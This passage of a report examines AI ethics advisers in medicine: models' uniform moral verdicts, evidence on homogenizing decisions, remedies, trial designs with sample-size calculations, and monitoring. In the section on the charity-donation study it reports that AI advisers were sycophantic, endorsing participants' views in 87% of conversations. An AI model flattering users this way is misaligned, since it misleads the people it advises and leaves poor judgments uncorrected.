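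The comparison is between 25 people and one model asked ten times, and a single doctor asked ten times might be just as consistent as the model. Consistency is usually good in one adviser, but it becomes a concern when that adviser serves thousands of doctors, because they all get the same answer to a question that would otherwise have split them 18 to 7.

Wording questions differently would add only a little variety to the advice. When researchers paraphrased the sentences that carried the moral conflict, three leading models changed fewer than 9% of their recommendations on average, compared with 3% when given the same text again. Reversing the values in those sentences changed 23%. The models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, but about 99% of their answers recommended one option, even when the models were free not to choose.

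The researchers inferred priorities from choices, because people and models don't always act on the values they profess. They labelled each option +1 if it promotes one of the four principles of medical ethics, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting one option's labels from the other's gives a difference, Δ, for each principle. They then found the weights, w, that best predict the choices, where p is the probability of choosing the first option:

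log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

In one case, the doctor can hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will, which protects the patient from harm but violates autonomy. Someone who keeps accepting a risk of harm in order to respect patients' choices gets a large weight for autonomy. The researchers then converted the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

As a group, the doctors gave autonomy a share of 44%. GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro gave it only 6% to 13%. The other eight models fell within the range around the doctors' collective priorities that included 95% of individual doctors. The models also differed from one another, and there was no clear sign that they varied less than the doctors did. This fits the earlier finding that two models give conflicting advice on about one medical dilemma in five.

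So the models don't all share one moral outlook, and the danger comes from using a single model everywhere. A doctor who cares little about autonomy affects only her own patients, and they may meet a colleague who objects, but a model with the same priorities would affect patients at every hospital that uses it. Four of these 12 models have priorities that would be unusual even for an individual doctor.

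The exact priorities are less certain than the consistency. When other doctors relabelled the options, the top priority changed for six of the 12 models, although the models closest to the doctors remained the same. The doctors were unpaid volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres. The cases also ruled out delay and compromise. For the patient on the ventilator, an ethicist would probably suggest bringing his son and daughter together first, but nobody could choose that.

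### Who gets the kidney

Older models were just as decisive about scarce organs. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which of two patients should receive a kidney, and compared their answers with those people had given in earlier studies. Across 14 pairs of patients, 17% of the people's answers went against the most common choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers.

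When the researchers let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing which patient got the kidney, people often did so and models rarely did. Rewording the option as "I need more information" or "both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference. Some models also did not make trade-offs that people made. Two DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient, regardless of how ill that patient was or how much they drank, while people sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had been seriously ill.

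Indecision isn't always wise, though. The people in these studies had no specified medical training, and Hosseini suggests in Fetzer (2026), *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State University article, that they may have hesitated to avoid responsibility for the outcome. A model that flipped coins would preserve variety, but a patient's treatment would then depend on chance, which is also the problem when it depends on which doctor is on duty. It would be more useful for the model to report that the case is close and explain why to the doctor.

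Models seem to understate disagreement in everyday dilemmas too. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that models matched people's judgments well where people agreed, but missed much of the variation where people disagreed. The models also relied on a narrower set of values than people did.

### Whether people converge

People can get the same advice from a model and still make different decisions. Most of the evidence on whether using AI makes people more alike comes from studies of writing.

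Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared 1,039 essays from New York Times debates with essays that five leading models wrote on the same questions. About 65% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended basic hygiene without the anxiety. Only two of the nine human writers made that argument, and others wrote about religious purification or how cultures define hygiene differently. The newspaper had invited its writers, presumably to get a range of views, so ordinary people's arguments are probably less varied than theirs.

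Some of that sameness may carry over to people who write with a model's help. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use it, and those without a firm view may have relied on it most.

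*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found a similar trade-off in creative work. Individual results improved with AI help, but they varied less from person to person as more people used the same AI agent.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied a decision closer to a moral one, and their results point the other way. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first talked to ChatGPT-5.5, some to another participant and some to nobody. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversation, however, it adapted to each person's view, so the amounts it suggested averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers'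 suggestions.

Average donations didn't clearly differ between the groups. Donations varied about as much with AI advice as without it, with a standard deviation of around £24 in each group by a rough calculation from the published margins of error. Asking a model for a single verdict, as VALUEPRISM and the kidney study did, may therefore overstate how uniform its advice is in real conversations.

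The AI advisers probably preserved variety because they were sycophantic. They endorsed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. An adviser that leaves people roughly where they started would also preserve the arbitrary differences between doctors that a good adviser should reduce.

No study seems to have tested whether professionals' moral decisions become more alike when they share an adviser. A shared adviser could plausibly have this effect, since people often follow AI moral advice, and chatbots built to argue for one moral theory have shifted users towards it. But persuasion doesn't always produce agreement. In the trolley experiments, advice to push the stranger probably reversed the majority view without making people's judgments much more alike. The size and even the direction of the effect among doctors or caseworkers are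 unknown.

### Remedies and their costs

A hospital could show its doctors the answers of several models. Since models weigh values differently, the intensive care doctor might see three answers in favor of stopping the ventilator and two in favor of continuing. Chandak and colleagues suggest such juries of models, but point out that each question would cost more and take longer, and that choosing the models and counting their votes are moral decisions too. A simple majority vote would hide the disagreement, so showing each answer separately would be better. Doctors would then have more to read, and *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) warns that extra assistants can distract people.

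Consulting several models also protects less well against factual mistakes than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. If five models give the doctor the same survival rate, she has less reason to trust it than if five independent experts had given it.

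Using several models also doesn't supply all the arguments that people would. When Kim, Chang and colleagues told their five models to vary their answers and pooled the results, they recovered 98% of the main arguments that several people had made, but 68% of those that only one person had made. The models most often missed unusual objections, which are also the ones a doctor is least likely to think of herself.

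Another remedy is to show the spread of expert opinion, for example by telling the doctor that 18 of 25 colleagues would stop treatment in a similar case and seven would continue. This would show her that the question is open. But she might take the majority view as the answer, and if every hospital used the same 25 experts, their shared blind spots would spread as easily as a model's. Consulting experts also takes time. VALUEPRISM's 50 cases took each doctor about an hour, and no panel could judge every new patient in time.

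A model could estimate the spread instead, but models aren't yet good at this. Dickerson and colleagues trained several smaller models on people's kidney decisions, which made them better at predicting choices and more likely to flip a coin. Yet more than 60% of their coin flips came when the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped one. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* reports more success with a prompt that encourages models to consider a wider range of values, which substantially narrowed the gap between their judgments and people's.

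Adapting advice to the patient's values is the most attractive remedy in principle, because the remaining differences in treatment would then come from patients. Chandak and colleagues say that current evidence suggests models are hard to steer towards a different set of values. Even a model that adapted perfectly would need an accurate account of the patient's values. A doctor who believed the son of the man on the ventilator would describe different values from one who believed the daughter, so the same model would give them different advice, and the man's treatment would again depend on which doctor was on duty.

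## How to evaluate an AI ethics adviser

A hospital cannot fully evaluate an AI ethics adviser from its advice alone, because the patient's care depends on what the doctor decides. An evaluation should therefore test doctors using the adviser, and compare them with doctors working alone and doctors who consult a human ethicist.

### Testing the doctor with the adviser

*AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 diagnosed cases well on its own, but doctors who could use it did not reason significantly better than doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial on managing patients' care, GPT-4 raised doctors' scores but also slowed them down. A hospital that had tested GPT-4 only on its own would have expected it to improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and would not have found that it slowed them down when managing care.

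Users' opinions of the adviser can also mislead evaluators. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants found ChatGPT-5.5 far more rational than human advisers (d = 0.98) and its advice far more convincing (d = 0.91), yet both led to similar donations.

The comparison with a human matters because ethicists also make mistakes and sometimes agree too readily, but it is hard to set up. Maier and colleagues promised participants that there was no deception, yet only 64% of those who were chatting with a person believed they were. A hospital could avoid this problem by having its ethicist talk to doctors face to face, as in a normal consultation. The trial would then compare the two whole services the hospital has to choose between, but it wouldn't show whether any difference came from the advice or from the meeting.

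The test also has to match the adviser's job. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, participants opted for no AI adviser in 12% of choices when the task was consultation and in 38% when the AI would act on their behalf. A system's good results in commenting on cases are weak evidence that it would also do well at drafting orders to stop treatment.

### Deciding how the advice should work

Health researchers would call ethics consultation a complex intervention, meaning that it has several interacting parts and nobody is sure which of them produce its effects. *Do we understand the intervention* contrasts this with an insulin injection, which clinicians can easily standardise and whose mechanism is well known.

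*A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions* (Skivington, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) advises researchers to begin with a "programme theory", an account of how the intervention should produce its effects and under what conditions. For an adviser that asks questions, the theory might be that the questions prompt the doctor to talk to the family again, and that she learns something that changes her decision. Researchers can check each step. If doctors read the questions but never call the daughter, researchers know where the theory failed. Without such process measures, researchers who found no benefit couldn't tell whether the advice was useless or nobody had read it.

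Different ethics services need different outcome measures. In moral case deliberation, a facilitator helps staff discuss a case without telling them what to do, to improve how they think about moral problems. The ethicist in Andereck's trial looked for conflicts and tried to resolve them, which should affect patients more directly. *Do we understand the intervention* suggests judging the first service mainly by changes in staff and the second mainly by changes in care. AI advisers that ask questions differ from those that give verdicts in a similar way.

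Advisers that give verdicts and advisers that ask questions should both be tested on the quality of the decisions they lead to and on whether users can still decide without them. If each were tested only against its own aims, an adviser that gives verdicts could pass even if its users lost the ability to decide without it, and one that asks questions could pass even if it led to worse decisions for patients.

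Satisfaction and length of stay are poor measures of human ethics consultation, and for the same reasons they aren't enough to evaluate an AI adviser. Bell and colleagues add that ethicists have criticised cost and "nonbeneficial" treatment as measures because they miss what patients value. A validated questionnaire covering 26 outcomes of moral case deliberation is one of the better tools, but it relies on staff self-reports, and people are poor judges of whether advice has influenced them.

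Results from one hospital may not apply to another. Skivington and colleagues cite a smoking prevention programme that worked particularly well in close-knit communities with a single secondary school. An adviser that helps doctors who have an ethicist on site could do harm in a small hospital at night, when nobody is available to correct it. Magelssen, Karlsen and colleagues (2020) studied new ethics committees in four Norwegian municipalities in *Implementing clinical ethics committees as a complex intervention*. They argue that introducing such a service is itself a complex intervention, and recommend a small test before a large one.

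### A measure for each effect

| Possible effect | What to measure | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse decisions | Switching after sound advice and after planted faulty advice | Doctors switch about equally often |
| Deference | Switching after good and poor reasons for the same recommendation | The quality of the reasons makes no difference |
| Gain or loss of skill | Unaided judgment of new cases weeks later | Doctors do worse than those who had no advice |
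| Shifted responsibility | The doctor's and outsiders' ratings of the same decision | The doctor feels less responsible, but others blame her as much |
| Homogenization | Spread of decisions on the same case | Doctors agree where experts don't |

The denominator of a switching rate should include only cases where the switch was possible. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI system's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, correctly in 29 and wrongly in 38. The paper reports a 7% rate of automation bias (38 of 560). But the 560 include cases where this mistake was impossible because the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong. The dermatology doctors who used CORA gave up a right answer for its wrong one in 2% of all their decisions, but in 35%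 of the cases where that was possible, which is the figure to use in the reliance formula.

Researchers can test whether an adviser's reasons matter by varying them separately from its recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* combined two recommendations with two justifications to produce four replies per dilemma. Someone choosing between a promotion and more time with his children might read that he should refuse the job because being present matters, or because refusing keeps him free for a bigger offer. Before the experiment, 42 people who didn't know the intended labels identified each reply's recommendation and underlying value. The researchers required them to be at least 85% accurate, and about equally accurate whether or not they shared the value. A hospital could combine sound and faulty recommendations with good and poor reasons, after checking that doctors outside the trial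 can tell the reasons apart.

Measuring responsibility requires asking both the people who make decisions and the people who judge those decisions. A hospital could adapt the punishment experiment by Leib and colleagues by asking doctors how responsible they feel for their decisions. Outside evaluators would then judge the doctors' responsibility for the same decisions, and some of them, chosen at random, would be told that an AI system gave advice. This would show whether doctors feel relieved of responsibility when other people still hold them responsible.

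Evaluators can detect homogenization only if many doctors judge the same case, though the doctors' notes also offer a clue. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which a classifier couldn't reliably distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of doctors whose patients hadn't. This suggests the doctors weren't copying wholesale, but two doctors can reach the same verdict in different words.

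### A trial with three groups

Suppose several hospitals recruit intensive care doctors and randomly assign each doctor to get a verdict from an AI, questions from an AI, or no advice. Over six weeks, every doctor judges twelve written cases. For each case, she chooses an option, says how sure she is, reads the advice if there is any, and decides again. Doctors in the no-advice group get the same amount of time to reconsider, because otherwise the other two groups might do better just from thinking longer.

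In three of the six cases that contain a clear rule, such as a valid written refusal, the verdict adviser recommends breaking the rule. The questioning adviser can also mislead, by asking a question with a false premise. For example, it might ask, "Since he left no written instructions, whose account of his wishes should count most?" when the chart contains a letter from the patient. A doctor who accepts the premise would have no reason to look for the letter.

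Reasonable doctors disagree about the other six cases. Chance determines which option the verdict adviser recommends, whether its reasons are good or poor, and which side the questioning adviser's questions favour.

Four weeks after the last case, all the doctors judge six new cases without help and explain their decisions. The cases must be new because doctors might remember their answers to old ones. Markers who don't know which group each doctor was in score the explanations. If the questioning group does best, that supports Lara's argument for Socratic advisers. If the verdict group does worse than the group without advice, that would be the first direct evidence of the skill loss Vallor fears, though ten weeks may be too short for it to appear.

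Asking doctors to decide before they see the advice is the only way to observe whether they change their answers, but it may also protect them from bad advice. To test this, the trial could skip the first answer in four of the cases and compare the groups' final decisions. Three faulty answers in twelve is a high error rate, which may make doctors more cautious and make over-reliance look rarer than it would be in practice. The errors harm nobody because the patients are invented, and the researchers can reveal the errors once the trial ends.

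Written cases also leave out the conversation in which a doctor learns most of what she needs to know. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a trial in which doctors received AI suggestions while questioning a simulated patient. An ethics trial could have actors play the son and daughter, but this would cost much more than using written cases.

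### How many doctors

The number of doctors depends mainly on the smallest effect worth detecting. For two equal groups:

Doctors per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real effect. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. A d of 0.25 would move an average doctor from the middle of the scores to about the 60th percentile, which seems realistic and large enough to matter. The formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0625 = 250.9, so the trial needs 251 doctors per group, or 753 across the three groups. If 15% dropped out before the delayed test, the trial would have to recruit almost 900.

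Extra cases don't reduce this number much. Twelve answers from one doctor measure her judgment more precisely, but they don't show how other doctors would respond.

Doctors on the same ward talk to each other, and one who has a useful chatbot may lend it to a colleague in the no-advice group. Researchers can prevent this by assigning everyone on a ward to the same group. But colleagues tend to think alike, so each adds less new information. If each ward has m doctors and scores within a ward have a correlation of ρ, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as many doctors as one that assigns them individually. The table assumes wards of ten doctors and a correlation of 0.05.

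| Smallest effect to detect (d) | Doctors per group, randomised individually | Doctors per group, randomised by ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 569 |
| 0.25 | 251 | 364 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 91 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 36 |

Randomising wards is probably still the better choice if sharing is common. If the groups overlapped as much as they did in the 2003 trial of ethics consultation, the measured effect would shrink by about half, and detecting a true effect of d = 0.25 would then take about 1,100 doctors per group.

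Most trials of doctors using AI are far smaller than this. A trial that splits 70 doctors between two groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the groups differ by about 0.67 standard deviations or more. A small trial that finds no loss of skill is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

A single hospital can answer some questions with fewer people by comparing each doctor's responses to different advisers. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* needed only 75 to 100 participants because everyone saw every kind of adviser. A hospital could use a group that size to test whether good reasons persuade its doctors more than poor ones. It couldn't study lasting skill this way, because any skill a doctor gained or lost with one adviser would carry over to the next.

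### Scoring cases without an agreed answer

In the six cases with a clear rule, scoring is simple. The other six need a method that doesn't assume one option is right.

A panel of experts can help if researchers record its disagreements. Mitsuyama and colleagues had three people rate the difficulty of their 60 dilemmas independently and then reach a consensus, but a consensus rating doesn't show which cases divided the raters. Suppose instead that 25 experts vote privately on the ventilator case, and 18 would stop treatment. A doctor who would continue agrees with a sizable minority of the experts, so she shouldn't lose marks. If 70% of doctors without advice would stop and 95% of those with verdict advice would, the adviser has produced more agreement among doctors than there is among the experts. With only 25 votes, though, the true share of such experts who would stop could plausibly be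 anywhere from about 54% to 90%, so researchers should look for this pattern across many cases.

Doctors could also estimate how the panel voted. A doctor who guesses 70% understands that the case is contested, whichever option she prefers, while one who guesses 100% doesn't. Researchers could use these estimates to test whether advice makes people overconfident, without taking a side themselves.

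Markers could assess the written explanations on the five skills that Kilov and colleagues tested in language models: spotting the morally relevant facts, weighing them, linking them to reasons, reaching a coherent judgment and noticing what information is missing. The last skill is particularly useful here because a doctor who writes "I would need to ask the daughter what he said last year" has shown good judgment without choosing an option. The markers should work independently, and researchers should report how often the markers disagree.

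A more ambitious approach is to compare the effects of AI advice and informed discussion. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) did this for political opinions in *DeliberationBench*. They used deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefings, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts and state their views again. They then had 4,088 Americans discuss either the same proposals or travel with one of six AI models.

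Across 65 proposals, policy conversations tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. The travel conversations showed no such link. The six models had similar effects, even though users rated GPT-5 well below the others on several qualities.

The match was far from complete. The polls had brought people's views closer together and narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on an eleven-point scale. The AI conversations barely changed that gap and slightly increased the overall spread of opinion, though not significantly more than the travel chats did. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one explanation but didn't test it.

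The poll-based benchmark has limits. Organisers of a poll have to choose the briefing materials, which can never be completely neutral. The method comes from Western liberal democracy, all the data are American, and polls go out of date. A model might also do better than the poll, for example by supplying a fact that the briefings lacked, and shouldn't be penalised for that. *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* adds that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. It therefore advises against training models to match the polls, and treats a missing or negative link with the poll results as a reason to investigate.

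A hospital network could adapt the idea by bringing together doctors, nurses, former patients and relatives to discuss difficult cases. If the group became more reluctant to stop treatment before hearing from the whole family, while doctors using the adviser became less reluctant, the network should find out why. The method works better for recurring kinds of cases than for individual patients, who can't wait for a panel.

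### Monitoring the adviser in use

A trial can't show everything that will happen when hundreds of doctors use an adviser under pressure, so its use should be recorded after the trial. The most basic record is a log of overrides, the cases in which a doctor rejects a recommendation. Records should also include the doctor's view before the advice, the full conversation and her final decision. Without these, reviewers can't tell whether a doctor changed her mind or already agreed with the advice, or whether she asked several times and chose the answer she preferred.

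Override rates are hard to interpret on their own. If doctors rejected 20% of recommendations in January and 5% in December, the adviser may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking. A hospital could find out which by occasionally giving doctors invented cases with planted errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, used synthetic cases in this way and argues that language models make such simulations affordable.

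Keeping the log can also bias the decisions it records. If doctors have to justify only their overrides, agreeing becomes the easier choice, as it was for the benefits caseworker with eighty claims a day. Asking doctors for a sentence of explanation in a random sample of cases, whatever the decision, would remove that incentive. The log holds private information about patients, so it needs the same protection as their charts.

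Most incident reviews begin with a complaint or a bad outcome. *When Medical AI Works Well* (Gilbert, 2026) points out that some of the most important effects of medical AI may appear when it works as intended. If an adviser persuades every doctor to stop treatment two days earlier, no single case may look like a mistake. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of cases in which the doctor followed the advice and nobody complained.

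Interviews with staff can show why they follow or ignore advice, but are unlikely to detect lost skill. Most participants in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, a small pretest of an interview guide, didn't fear losing their clinical autonomy. That is useful information about morale, but a doctor whose judgment was slowly getting worse might give the same answer.

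An adviser can also change when its developer updates the model. The hospital should keep a fixed set of cases and rerun them after each update. It should run each case several times, as Mitsuyama and colleagues did with their dilemmas, because a new answer matters only if the old model consistently gave a different one. Some of the cases should be unpublished, since the model may have trained on the public ones. Chanda and colleagues dealt with this problem by writing questions from case reports that appeared after their models' training ended.

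The set should include pairs of cases that differ only in what the patient wants. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested whether models respond to patients' stated preferences, using the only 22 usable cases found in 98,759 real notes by health workers. If an update makes the adviser less responsive to patients' preferences, the hospital should stop using it for decisions that involve them until doctors have tested it again.

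Repeating a full human trial for every update would be impractical. Kroner Dale and colleagues propose simulating users with AI and running a new experiment with people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. This would save money, but simulated users tend to disagree with each other less than real people do, so a simulation of doctors might not show a change that affects only a minority of real ones.

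### Who already does this

No hospital, regulator or AI company seems to require a test of how an ethics adviser affects the people who use it. The closest hospital example is Stanford Health Care, which has researchers assess the ethics of AI tools proposed for its hospitals. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Healthcare AI*, the researchers work with patient representatives and interview developers and the clinicians who will use each tool. Their findings inform a wider review of the tool's usefulness, fairness and cost. This process could identify many problems before clinicians start using an adviser, but interviews can't measure how often they would follow bad advice.

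*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (2026) calls for ethical reasoning that auditors can inspect, explicit conditions for human override, and trials in real settings under a regulator's supervision. It mainly addresses systems that may act with little human oversight, and its suggestions are so far only proposals.

Among public bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute comes closest to this kind of evaluation, because it publishes experiments on how chatbots influence people. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,302 people in the UK, some of whom discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two weeks later, 75% of them said they had followed its advice. The figure was 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's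 *Stop asking AI for life advice*. Yet the advice didn't improve their well-being, so the high rate of compliance doesn't show that it helped. The trial shows that a government body can run a large experiment on AI advice and follow up with participants, but it didn't include deliberately faulty advice or test whether participants could judge a new problem alone.
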